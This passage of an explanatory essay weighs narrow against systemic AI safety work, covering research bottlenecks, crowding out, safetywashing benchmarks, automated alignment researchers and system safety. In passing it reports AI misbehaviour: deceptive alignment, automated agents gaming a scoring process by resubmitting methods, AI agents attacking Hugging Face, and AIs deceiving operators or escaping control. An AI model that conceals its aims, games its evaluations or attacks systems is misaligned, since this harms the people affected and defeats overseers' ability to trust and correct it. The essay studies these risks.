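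In the postmortem, Wentworth explains why people might work on the wrong problems, but he openly assumes that they do and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also accepts that the selection would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. One commenter objected that nobody has shown that eliciting latent knowledge or debate is hopeless, so the newcomer may have given up at the first difficulty. Another pointed out that highly theoretical work lacks reliable feedback, and a theorist may end up with elegant mathematics that has no practical use.

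One reader of the road-trip story had the opposite impression of the same community. In his experience, everyone wants to synthesise ideas and remove the key bottleneck, and too few want to do the routine research that a synthesis requires. He suggested that this is because theories bring more prestige than individual findings. But the number of good theories depends on the number of findings, so in his view, once there are enough theorists, another one mostly takes credit for something a colleague would have discovered anyway. He didn't claim to know whether the field had reached that point, and neither side had any figures.

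Wentworth said that interpretability, a popular research area, might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. He considered most work on debate and similar forms of oversight basically useless for aligning AIs significantly smarter than people. But he allowed that some of this research, especially demonstrations of alarming behaviour, could help the political case for AI safety. If so, a narrow experiment could serve a systemic purpose even if it failed at its technical one.

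### Fields without a central problem

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes the assumption that every field has a big central problem. In many fields, he says, people mostly make components work slightly better, and the components combine without much trouble. His examples include medicine, education, mechanical engineering and computer chess, but his main one is the use of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to make AI more capable. He thinks the parts of this work are mostly independent and that the gains from improving them multiply together.

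Suppose five teams each improve a different component by 20%. If the effects multiply, the whole gets better by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and no team needs to know what the others are doing. But a factory with five machines in a row can produce only as much as its slowest machine allows, so making the other four 20% faster doesn't increase output. Even when effects multiply, the product is zero if any factor is zero.

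Wentworth answered that deep learning now advances through small steps because people have already solved its central problem. He thinks alignment has not reached that stage, and that progress on the smaller problems of today's methods probably won't carry over to whatever solves the central one. Greenblatt said progress looked more continuous to him. He agreed that a new paradigm can make a lot of earlier work useless, and that this has happened at least once in every field he listed, but he said that in many fields it doesn't happen often.

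Language research went through such a change when ChatGPT came out, according to researchers quoted in *Mo Putera's Shortform*. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems a large percentage of researchers were working on disappeared in a day. R. Thomas McCoy said it was reasonably common for someone else's work to eliminate a specific project, but that ChatGPT eliminated entire types of research.

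This fits Wentworth's story well, since people had spent years on parts that the main solution didn't need. But it also supports Greenblatt. According to one reply to the postmortem, some older researchers had insisted that neural networks were only matching patterns and that real progress required understanding the essence of language. Neural networks improved anyway, and the more direct approaches did no better. The writer also guessed that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference are useless for building general AI, even though the field is advancing alarmingly fast. So a field can advance through a minority of its small contributions even if most are worthless.

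Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. His critic replied that this had long been true of AI research too, and that the scaling laws paper, which showed how a model's performance improves with its size, went almost unnoticed when it appeared.

A mechanical engineer who now works in AI governance suggested that whether a small contribution helps depends on the kind of project. When engineers design a new surgical robot, the hard part is usually finding out what it has to do, such as which tools it must hold and how far it must reach. Even the best design fails if those requirements are wrong. In standardised fields such as heating and ventilation, engineers know the requirements much better, and progress may consist of many small improvements. Robotics as a whole looks like a long series of modest advances,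 but he thought that one or a few problems held it back in any given five years. The main obstacle was once gearboxes and is now mostly vision and batteries. Someone choosing a project may therefore face a severe bottleneck even in a field that seems to have progressed steadily over fifty years.

### How would anyone know where the bottleneck is?

Even if there is a bottleneck, people may be unable to identify it in advance. In a reply to Wentworth that appears in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Mark Xu first considers the case where total risk is the sum of separate risks. In that case, people should work on whichever risk falls fastest per unit of effort, which may not be the largest. Suppose one danger accounts for 30 percentage points of risk and another for 5. If a year's work would take 0.1 points off the first or 0.5 off the second, the second is the better use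 of the year.

Xu was responding to the idea of an "epsilon fallacy", which the essay *The Epsilon Fallacy* describes as the mistake of pursuing many small gains while neglecting the largest one. (Epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.) Readers of the essay argued over carbon emissions from American energy generation, which fell by 28% between 2005 and 2017. One thought the figures refuted the thesis. A defender conceded that the largest factor was not as dominant as the essay predicted, but said it was still larger than all the others combined. He agreed that wind and solar power had cut emissions substantially, but asked what else the same effort could have achieved.

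Xu says people can commit the fallacy in both directions. They can waste effort on a reduction merely because it is a reduction, or on a large risk merely because it is large. The emissions figures show which causes contributed most in the past, but someone deciding what to do next also needs to know how much the next unit of effort would achieve.

If several parts all have to work, their chances multiply instead of adding, so following Xu's rule often means working on the bottleneck after all. If one part has a 1% chance of working and another has a 50% chance, the chance that both work is 0.5%. Adding one percentage point to the first part's chance doubles this to 1%, while adding one to the second's only raises it to 0.51%. The second part is still the better choice for someone who has no idea how to improve the first.

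Xu also doubts that people have a good record of finding bottlenecks by thinking rather than by trying many things and seeing what works. If the bottleneck could be in any of several places, work on each is informative, because success rules out a possible bottleneck and failure is evidence that the difficulty lies there. One candidate is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training to conceal other aims, but Xu thinks approaches to alignment could fail in other ways too. He encourages people who believe they have found the bottleneck to work on it, and fully supports Wentworth in doing so.

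Wentworth agreed that not knowing the bottlenecks would be a good objection in general, but he thinks people already know enough to identify them in alignment. Xu replied that they probably disagreed about how to tell when one knows enough. Neither offered a way to settle that. This matters for people new to the field, because anyone who lacks Wentworth's confidence about where the bottleneck is has a reason to follow Xu and try things, at least when trying takes little time or effort.

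### Betting on a route

A reader called Ruby thought the friends could make a reasonable guess about the main road. Suppose there are two main candidates, and Ruby gives Interstate 5 a 65% chance. It would make sense to look for a petrol station along it, especially if someone else is already buying snacks. Ruby would keep track of the bet and switch if the odds changed.

Suppose specialised work is worth 10 if the field takes the route it was meant for and nothing otherwise, while general work is worth 4 on any route.

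| Kind of work | Value if it fits | Chance that it fits | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Specialised for one route with a 65% chance | 10 | 65% | 6.5 |
| Specialised for one of twenty equally likely routes | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Specialised, but fits twelve of the twenty routes | 10 | 60% | 6 |

With these values, specialised work is the better choice whenever it has more than a 40% chance of fitting. Wentworth accepted Ruby's point for anyone who really can give one route a 65% chance, but he was worried about cases where nobody knows what the options are. The last row represents his mountain pass, which can beat both snacks and a guess about the main road.

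People who bet on a route can easily overlook the routes nobody has thought of yet. Suppose Ruby's 65% assumes that one of the known routes will win, but there is a 30% chance that the field takes an unknown one. Interstate 5's chance of winning is then 0.7 × 65%, or about 46%, and the bet is worth 4.6, still slightly better than general work. If the chance of an unknown route is 40%, the bet is worth 3.9 and general work is better.

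The choice also looks different for a whole field. Twenty researchers doing general work would produce a total value of 80 if each added 4, but the amount of useful general work is limited. Suppose three people can do all of it, producing 12 between them, and any others would add nothing. The other seventeen would then do better to each take a different route. Each has an expected value of only 0.5, but together that makes 8.5. The field is right to have them try, even though at least sixteen of them will turn out to have wasted their time.

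One reader defended apparently insignificant research on similar grounds, saying that the wasted work may be needed to get useful results that nobody could have identified in advance. Another noted sarcastically that hardly anyone would have picked mould in a petri dish or fogged photographic film as promising general subproblems, though they led to penicillin and the discovery of radiation. Wentworth replied that usefulness is hard to predict, but not that hard. He thinks plenty of research is predictably worthless and that people resist the idea because they want to believe their own work is valuable. Many of them may have that motive, but knowing this doesn't help anyone estimate the chance that a particular project will fit.

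### Walls and bridges

Bailey (2026), in *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, gives a different explanation for why people in the field disagree about small contributions. Some think of safety as a wall, where every additional brick helps, whatever state the wall is in. Others think of it as a bridge, which is useless until it reaches the other side.

Bailey's own work on standards for evaluations, the tests that measure what models can do and how they behave, is work on a wall. Aviation and rocketry have solid safety standards, and he thinks a mature AI safety field will need them too. He doesn't have a complete account of how they would prevent a catastrophe, and on the wall view he doesn't need one as long as they are a step in the right direction. MIRI's request for an international treaty is work on a bridge. As Bailey understands it, MIRI thinks nothing less would solve the problem.

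Interpretability could be a bridge or a wall, depending on how good the tools are. In the discussion of *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, one comment describes someone who believes that very good tools would make many safety improvements easy, but that without them researchers are working blindly. For that person, interpretability is a bridge now, because slightly better tools achieve almost nothing. It becomes a wall once the tools are good enough for each use of them to improve safety a little. So the same kind of work can change category, and people who disagree about which category it belongs to may only disagree about how far along it is.

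According to the same comment, the two views differ over whether the next bit of effort reduces the danger, not over the total amount of risk. Someone who thinks a disaster is very likely can still see a wall.

A critic who argued for the wall view compared AI safety with climate change. The Paris Agreement, a legally binding treaty, has helped but hasn't solved the problem, so even the most obvious candidate for a bridge turned out to be part of a wall. The treaty also depended on many small contributions. Losing one person who designs parts for instruments that measure gases in ice cores would do less harm than losing the head of the UN's climate secretariat, but without most of the people who do such small jobs, there might be no climate treaty to administer. The comparison is imperfect because a world that warms by two degrees is better off than one that warms by three, while MIRI thinks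 that a treaty that only briefly delays superintelligence may save nobody.

Another commenter proposed the analogy of a velociraptor enclosure with gaps in its wall. Building the wall higher is pointless until somebody closes the gaps. This analogy is closer to Wentworth's argument than the bridge is. A bridge needs a certain amount of work, and people who share a design can each contribute a piece. The friends in the road-trip story do plenty of work, but they do it before anyone knows where the road goes.

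### Will today's methods carry over?

How much these arguments matter to Ruth depends on whether methods for today's models will carry over to far more capable ones. If they will, she already knows roughly which approach the field is taking and can work on it with some confidence. If they won't, the field may end up taking a different approach that has no use for her technique.

Soares expects many small contributions to fail. He describes a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities begin to generalise very widely and its alignment does not keep up. He thinks this would probably break many of the properties that had made the AI safe until then. People can't simply test whether he is right. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the most fundamental difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to reject catastrophically dangerous options when it really has them,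 but nobody can safely give it those options to see what it does.

Greenblatt and Wentworth disagree most about how advanced an AI the methods need to work on. Wentworth thinks it is extremely obvious that a new paradigm will arrive before superintelligence. Greenblatt isn't sure that people will need a new paradigm before they can hand over all technical and strategic work to AIs that surpass humans at every mental task. If they don't, Ruth's technique only has to help make those AIs trustworthy, and the AIs can deal with what comes next.

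Wentworth thinks this plan would fail because of "slop", his word for work that looks fine at a quick look but isn't. If an AI's alignment research convinces its users but doesn't apply to the next kind of AI, people could rely on it and die. The AIs that take over the work would also have to build successors that stay aligned, and so would those successors. Wentworth regards these two difficulties as the core of the whole problem, so he thinks nobody can safely hand over the work until they have solved it. Greenblatt replied that people might assess whether an AI's judgement is good enough from things other than its alignment research. Even for wildly superhuman AI, he thought that careful and laborious use of current methods could directly bring the risk from a handover down to perhaps 25%, and he could imagine someone persuading him that it was considerably lower.

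One reply to the postmortem argued that anyone who expects very powerful AI within about five years should work within current methods, because the industry won't adopt a new paradigm quickly. That is a reason to bet on current methods even at poor odds, since work on a different approach may come too late to help.

By the end of the exchange, Wentworth had conceded that a developer could deliberately push today's methods to superintelligence and turn down every opportunity to change paradigm. He thought this very unlikely and wasn't sure it would work. Greenblatt said he would accept AI built with deep learning, even if another method were more competitive, so that current safety tools still applied. But a company in a race would be under pressure to choose the more competitive method. Whether Ruth's technique is still useful in ten years may therefore depend partly on whether someone with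 a strategy more like Tom's can change what companies gain by switching.

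## Would narrow safety work be done anyway?

Suppose inoculation prompting works, and keeps working on every future model. Ruth still has to ask whether the companies would have worked it out without her. They have large training teams, and they lose customers when their models misbehave in public. If they were six months behind her, then even if the technique is very valuable, her counterfactual impact is only the benefit of having it six months earlier.

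In 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that companies and governments tend to return to a certain level of safety effort when something disturbs it. The writer concluded that people should judge safety work by whether it changes that level. The writer thinks work resembling what companies already do hardly changes it, while policy advocacy and more ambitious research can.

### When someone else pays

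Harmful models bring lawsuits and regulation, and well-behaved ones improve a company's brand. In the writer's model, a company spends on safety until another dollar of safety work earns no more than a dollar spent making its models more capable. If outsiders do some of the same safety work for free, the company's next dollar on safety earns less, so it moves money to capabilities.

Suppose a company pays for 100 units of safety work and a donor funds 10 more. Eight of the donor's units are work the company was going to do anyway, and the other two are work it would never have paid for. The company then cuts its own programme to 92 units, so the total rises only from 100 to 102. Economists call this crowding out. The net effect on risk could be even smaller, because the company may spend the savings on capabilities.

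A company also saves money when someone does commercially useful safety work for less pay than an equally good replacement would want. The writer considers this effect minor because safety budgets are small.

A company can't cut more than it spends, though. If it would have put three units into a problem and a donor funds ten, at least seven of those units are new. Similarly, the writer thinks funders have lost little to crowding out so far because companies had few commercial reasons to work on anything relevant to existential risk until recently. The post also contains no measurements of how much companies cut back, so the eight in the example could just as well be one.

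### Making safety cheaper

However, Ruth is offering companies a technique rather than finished safety work. If it works, they can produce safety more cheaply themselves, and people often buy more of something when its price falls.

Suppose each unit of safety costs the company $20,000. The first unit is worth $119,000 to it, and each further unit is worth $1,000 less than the one before. The company stops at the hundredth unit, which is worth what it costs. If a new method halves the cost to $10,000, the company buys 110 units. It then spends $1.1 million instead of $2 million and gets more safety.

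| Situation | Company's units | Donor's units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A donor funds 10 units, 8 of which the company would have paid for | 92 | 10 | 102 |
| A new method halves the cost of each unit | 110 | 0 | 110 |

The total rises less if extra safety quickly loses its value to the company. For example, a company that only wants to pass a fixed legal test would do the same amount as before and keep the savings.

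Karnofsky relies on this effect when he argues for safety measures that put a company at little disadvantage. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a company can get very large safety benefits from a very small "safety tax", meaning the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Other companies are then more likely to copy the measure because it doesn't make them lose the race. He also thinks people who talk about pressuring companies forget that somebody has to work out what to ask for. The campaigners who won the cage-free pledges needed a cage-free standard first, and he sees a huge amount of similar work to do in AI.

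Karnofsky also hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company with a reputation for responsibility finds it easier to recruit, and its competitors have to become more responsible to keep up. This would make safety more valuable to a company rather than cheaper. If this effect adds $10,000 to the value of every unit in the example, the company again does 110 units, but it spends $2.2 million and has less left for capabilities. He works at a company that would benefit from such a reputation, so his optimism deserves some caution.

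More safety work doesn't always reduce danger, either. The talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* describes a "ditch of danger" between badly aligned systems, which nobody has much reason to deploy, and trustworthy ones. A system in the ditch does many useful things but still isn't trustworthy, and its owner has a huge incentive to deploy it because the profits are private and the risk falls on everyone. An easy technique that gets a system only that far could increase the risk. Critch (2024) argues more generally in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical field is certain to help regardless of how people apply it.

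### Fewer failures, less alarm

The forum writer's second mechanism works like a thermostat. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. Visible failures then become less common, and awareness and effort decline again. Effort settles at a level that seems adequate for the failures people can see, which may be far too low if AIs are hiding worse ones.

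In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writer thinks the attack gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to pay for safety and security and made it more plausible that further incidents would lead governments to act.

If the thermostat works as described, successful narrow work may cancel out its own benefit. Suppose Ruth's technique stops models from cheating in small, embarrassing ways but does nothing about a capable model that conceals its aims. Customers complain less, so there is less pressure to fund work on concealed aims. The writer concludes that preventing visible failures may be useless or even slightly harmful until AIs are capable of taking over, when people might no longer be able to learn from a failure.

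That is a lot to conclude from a simple model. It assumes that large failures lead to good policy, though the writer admits that governments may do too little or too much. It also assumes that failures grow if nobody prevents them, though the writer notes that a small failure may prompt companies to do the work that stops a larger one. People would also be hurt before policy improved. The argument is more convincing as a warning against work that removes the symptoms of a problem and leaves the cause.

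Neither mechanism applies to some research, because companies have little reason to fund it and it doesn't affect how many failures people see. The writer's examples are very ambitious approaches to alignment and methods for verifying a treaty. Both are bounded or at least technical, so the argument doesn't only support systemic work. But the writer recommends funding treaty verification and advocacy for policies against existential risk.

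Advocacy can also prompt an offsetting response: if donors put ten units into it, technology companies may put another eight into lobbying. This could be worse than crowding out, because a company can't cut its safety budget below zero but can answer ten units of advocacy with thirty of lobbying. The writer replies that the companies would at least have to pay for the lobbying, that the public doesn't trust them, and that each extra dollar of lobbying probably achieves less than the last. Advocates would also have plans ready when a serious incident made politicians willing to listen. The writer adds that advocates have the truth on their side, but most people who lobby believe the same of themselves.

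### What industry and academia were already doing

Long before this, people in the field had asked what work others would do without them. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they would help prevent an existential catastrophe, and for how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. He gave robustness, which means making systems work in conditions unlike their training, only 1 for helpfulness, partly because companies can't sell AI products without it. He expected its neglect score to fall from 5 in 2015 to 1 in 2030. He also gave learning people's preferences 1 for helpfulness, and expected its neglect score to fall to 0 by 2030.

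He judged whether work was worth doing separately from whether anyone else would do it. He gave interpretability 8 for helpfulness, although he expected its neglect score to fall from 8 to 2. He gave agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their decisions, only 3 for helpfulness, although he expected it to remain very neglected.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, another estimate from 2020, puts the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000. It then estimates how much of their work overlaps with making present systems safe, and how much of that would help with far more advanced systems. It assumes that this work is 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at advanced AI, but still concludes that academia might contribute about as much as the dedicated safety community.

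This example of the method uses invented percentages. Suppose 5% of 90,000 academics work on the safety of present systems, 90% work on capabilities, and 5% of the capabilities work also makes present systems safer. If 20% of all this safety work carries over to advanced AI, it is equivalent to the work of about 1,700 people. The 80% discount reduces that to about 340, which is still more than the roughly 110 researchers in a 2019 review of the dedicated field. But a 98% discount would leave only about 34.

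Most of the objections were about the discount. One commenter thought the core problems need focused attention from people who are trying to solve them, and guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work by value. The post listed about nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, and two from the dedicated community in a recent year that seemed more significant. Another commenter compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals. The same person did expect people outside the community, quite possibly in industry, to do much of the work, but more in the future than in 2020.

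### Safety that arrives with capability

Some safety problems may disappear without anyone working on them, because more capable models make fewer mistakes. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how much scores on safety benchmarks improve as models become more capable.

They gave each of several dozen language models a single capability score, based on tests of things like mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They combined the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the results along which the models differ most. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%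 with one another.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AIs | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
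| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability. They call it "safetywashing" to present a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. They advise researchers to work on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow, since developers are likely to solve the others by accident.

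Whether safety work would be done anyway can depend more on the measure researchers choose than on the subject they study. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Among chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure had a correlation of only 20.1%. A researcher who chose the Brier score could report great progress on calibration just by using a larger model.

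Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A high correlation also doesn't prove that scale will solve the problem, because the benchmark may leave out the dangerous cases. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since had time to train against some of these failures. Sycophancy got worse with scale in that sample, but a company might well fix it anyway because it is easy to measure and annoys customers.

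### Automated researchers

AI systems may soon do narrow safety work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set up a team of five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to fix one fault at a time in a small open model. The project was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

The ten faults were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, exploiting a flawed measure of success, and concealing uncertainty. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

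The researchers measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result each method closed. If the untrained model gets 60% and the trained one gets 80%, the method has closed half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model's result on every benchmark to score above zero. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and a monitor blocked those that copied answers from a stronger AI or used benchmark data. Because every method started from the same model, nobody could get a better score by switching to a larger one.

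According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Chen and colleagues found that the leading method for each fault also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and that the methods they selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method for another chance at a higher score.

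They also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while each human cost $150.

Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test an idea and improve it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so part of it was luck. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average across six people's ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The study therefore shows that agents can make many attempts at a problem where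 results can be scored, but it gives much less evidence about how they compare with good researchers who have a few weeks and a computer.

### Is well-specified work the first to go?

A narrow strategy produces a result that people can judge on its own, and automated researchers need a result that a program can judge. Many results meet both conditions. Ruth's experiment, for example, is very close to what the agents did about 1,600 times.

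Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already suggested dividing the work on this basis in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project. They wrote that every hour a person spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer and riskier bets that need human judgement. Their agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, at a cost of about $18,000, while two of the researchers had recovered 23% in a week of tuning existing methods. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

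Not all safety research is like this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Human judgement is also systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a test on a safe model implies about a dangerous one, or combining many pieces of evidence that may all share the same mistake. Agents that learn from human approval would tend to make the errors that people are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues also think apparently crisp tasks contain many small judgements. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

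*Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful. It argues that research taste may be hard to automate, but agents could try many things, discard most of the results and replicate the interesting ones several times. Even if humans still had to supply the taste, they would get far more done with all the engineering automated. The evidence on whether agents need human direction is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs given a human idea to start from did about as well as 30 runs without one. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents did better when each started with a different direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few approaches.

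So the work most exposed to automation is running experiments on problems that already have a good score. Somebody still has to create the score, and Wen and colleagues think that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark for agents to work against. Building one is still a narrow project, so Ruth could do that without switching to systemic work like Tom's. She could also use the agents herself to test fifty variants of her technique instead of one.

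### Earlier and better work

Even if a company or an AI would eventually have done the same work, its timing and quality still matter. If Ruth finds her technique two years before companies would have, they can use it on every model they train in those two years. The benefit is small if today's models are harmless, but large if some are dangerous or will help build their successors.

Quality matters because a company that wants fewer embarrassing outputs has a commercial reason to end the work once those outputs stop. Someone who cares about the underlying problem would also check whether the model has improved or has only learned to hide its behaviour. The forum writer gives this as a reason for people who worry about existential risk to do safety work inside companies, despite the equilibrium argument.

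Early research can also change what governments can demand. Critch argued in 2020 that legislators rarely pass a requirement that looks technically impossible. Companies can more easily claim that compliance is impossible when the methods are ten years away than when they are one year away. Once the methods exist, companies can still call the requirement unreasonable, but he thought this would be a little harder. He considered this use of early research the most important way for computer scientists to reduce existential risk. On his account, a narrow result that companies would have reached themselves might still help a law pass sooner.

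## Which risks does work on separate parts miss?

Ruth tests one model at a time. Even if every company adopted her technique and every model passed her tests, the models might still do serious harm together, or in an organisation that used them badly. People who favour systemic work often start from this possibility and borrow much of their argument from engineers who study accidents.

### A landing in which every part worked

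System safety means finding and controlling hazards across a whole system, including the people who operate it and the organisations they work for. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and one of the field's pioneers, discusses the loss of Mars Polar Lander in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The NASA spacecraft disappeared in December 1999. It sent no data during its descent, so investigators could only work out the most probable cause.

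The lander had sensors on its three legs to detect when they touched the ground, so that the software could then shut down the descent engines. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt probably made a sensor give a brief false signal, which was normal for legs of that design. The software stored the signal but didn't act on it yet. About 40 metres above the ground, it began checking for a touchdown, found the stored signal and shut down the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at roughly 80 kilometres per hour.

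In Leveson's account, the lander's legs produced a signal that engineers expected, and the software responded to it as its requirements specified. Neither part failed, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact. More reliable legs or more careful programming to the same requirements would therefore not have saved the lander.

Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a whole system, whereas a single part can be reliable. Finding the problem behind the accident required considering the legs, the software and the engines together, but a very small change to the code would have fixed it. The accident therefore doesn't show that the remedy has to be as broad as the analysis.

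### Reliable models and safe systems

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's distinction to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published the week before. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more AI models plus other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this definition of a system leaves out the users and the organisation around them. People who accept it may never consider remedies such as staff training, new working procedures or a ban on some uses.

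He argues that a system can be dangerous even when its parts are very reliable. For example, a government that wants to persecute a minority can do more harm with accurate facial recognition than with a version that keeps making mistakes. He also argues that a system can be safe even when some of its parts are unreliable. Weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but pilots also get live measurements and know how to respond when the weather changes.

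The second claim is harder to apply to the most dangerous kinds of AI. A bad forecast doesn't try to mislead the pilot, and the pilot can overrule it. If an AI could deceive its operators or take control from them, the people around it might have no chance to correct its errors.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain why reliability matters so much in such cases. They measure it in "nines". If p is the probability of success, the number of nines is

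k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A 90% chance of success is one nine of reliability and 99.99% is four, so each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. Most industries can stop at some acceptable number, but Hendrycks and Mazeika think each further nine is very valuable when a single failure would be permanent. They also think safety depends on the whole system, so someone can accept Leveson's argument and still think better components matter a great deal.

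Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can say what safety requires without knowing where and how people will use the AI. In many safety-critical settings, he would prefer simpler models or no AI at all. A hospital could follow this advice, but it helps less with the risks from a general-purpose model that millions of people already use, or from one that escapes from the company developing it.

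### Safety culture and incentives

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued more broadly that deep learning models, AI companies and the research community are complex systems, in which many parts interact and the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict from the parts. They object to asking every project for a short chain of events by which it will reduce risk. As an example, they point out that a smoker's cancer may have another cause, but avoiding cigarettes is still a good way to avoid cancer.

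Hendrycks and Mazeika list many factors of this kind, including deadlines, competition, the safety team's share of the budget and computing power, and the treatment of whistleblowers. Another is alarm fatigue, when staff stop taking alarms seriously after too many false ones. They pay most attention to safety culture, meaning the general attitude to safety within an organisation or field, and quote Leveson's view that it is the most important factor to fix in order to prevent future accidents.

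If Ruth's tests find a serious fault in a model two days before its release, her technique can remove it, but the company would have to retrain the model and miss the release date. Whether it does so depends on who can delay a release, how worried managers are about a competitor, and whether the last person who asked for a delay still works there. A more effective technique would not change any of these factors.

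However, narrow work can change some of the factors on the list. Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is anomaly detection, which means spotting behaviour or inputs that are unusual for a system. A better detector can reduce alarm fatigue by raising fewer false alarms. It can also make inspections cheaper, so that managers have less reason to skip them. If Ruth made her technique so quick that it no longer delayed a release, a company with a mediocre safety culture would find it easier to use.

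Hendrycks and Woodside accept that nobody can run a randomised trial to test whether safety culture prevents an existential catastrophe. They rely instead on what has helped in other dangerous industries, and they want the field to spread its efforts over several approaches. They also warn that indirect work can drift from its original goal, especially if the people doing it don't care much about that goal.

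One reader asked who would enforce a safety culture when a careless competitor could skip it and spend the time and money on making its models more capable. The same reader pointed out that engineers improve most systems by trying again after a failure, but they might not get another try with a misaligned AI. Another reader thought the essay was too quick to dismiss the study of parts. Epidemiologists, for example, break an epidemic down into simple rules for infection and recovery, then calculate how these interact over time. So studying parts can explain a complex system as long as researchers also model how the parts affect one another.

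### Structural risk

Discussions of AI risk often distinguish accidents, in which a system does something unintended, from misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) added a third category, structural risk, for harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors. GovAI's summary of the article gives AI's effects on nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict as examples that don't fit neatly into the other two categories.

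Suppose two countries each keep nuclear missiles on hidden submarines, so that neither can destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, and then both start using AI to find submarines more easily. The AI works as intended, and both governments only want to protect themselves. But each now has to worry about losing its missiles if it waits, so in a crisis both have more reason to fire first. Testing the AI for errors would not reveal this danger.

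Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking how a technology changes people's choices. The technology may create new conflicts between private gain and public harm, or make a competition look winner-take-all. Tom's problem, in which thousands of agents from different companies interact, partly fits this description. A pricing agent could be harmless on its own but start a price war, or keep prices high, when it interacts with forty others.

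In practice, the categories overlap. In the discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, so the label could excuse a company that makes a reckless decision in response to a bad incentive. Another writer came to find the categories more confusing than useful, because failures often involve a complicated mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives.

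### Gradual disempowerment

The most worrying structural argument doesn't need a war or a disaster to set it off. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and governments broadly serve human interests at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
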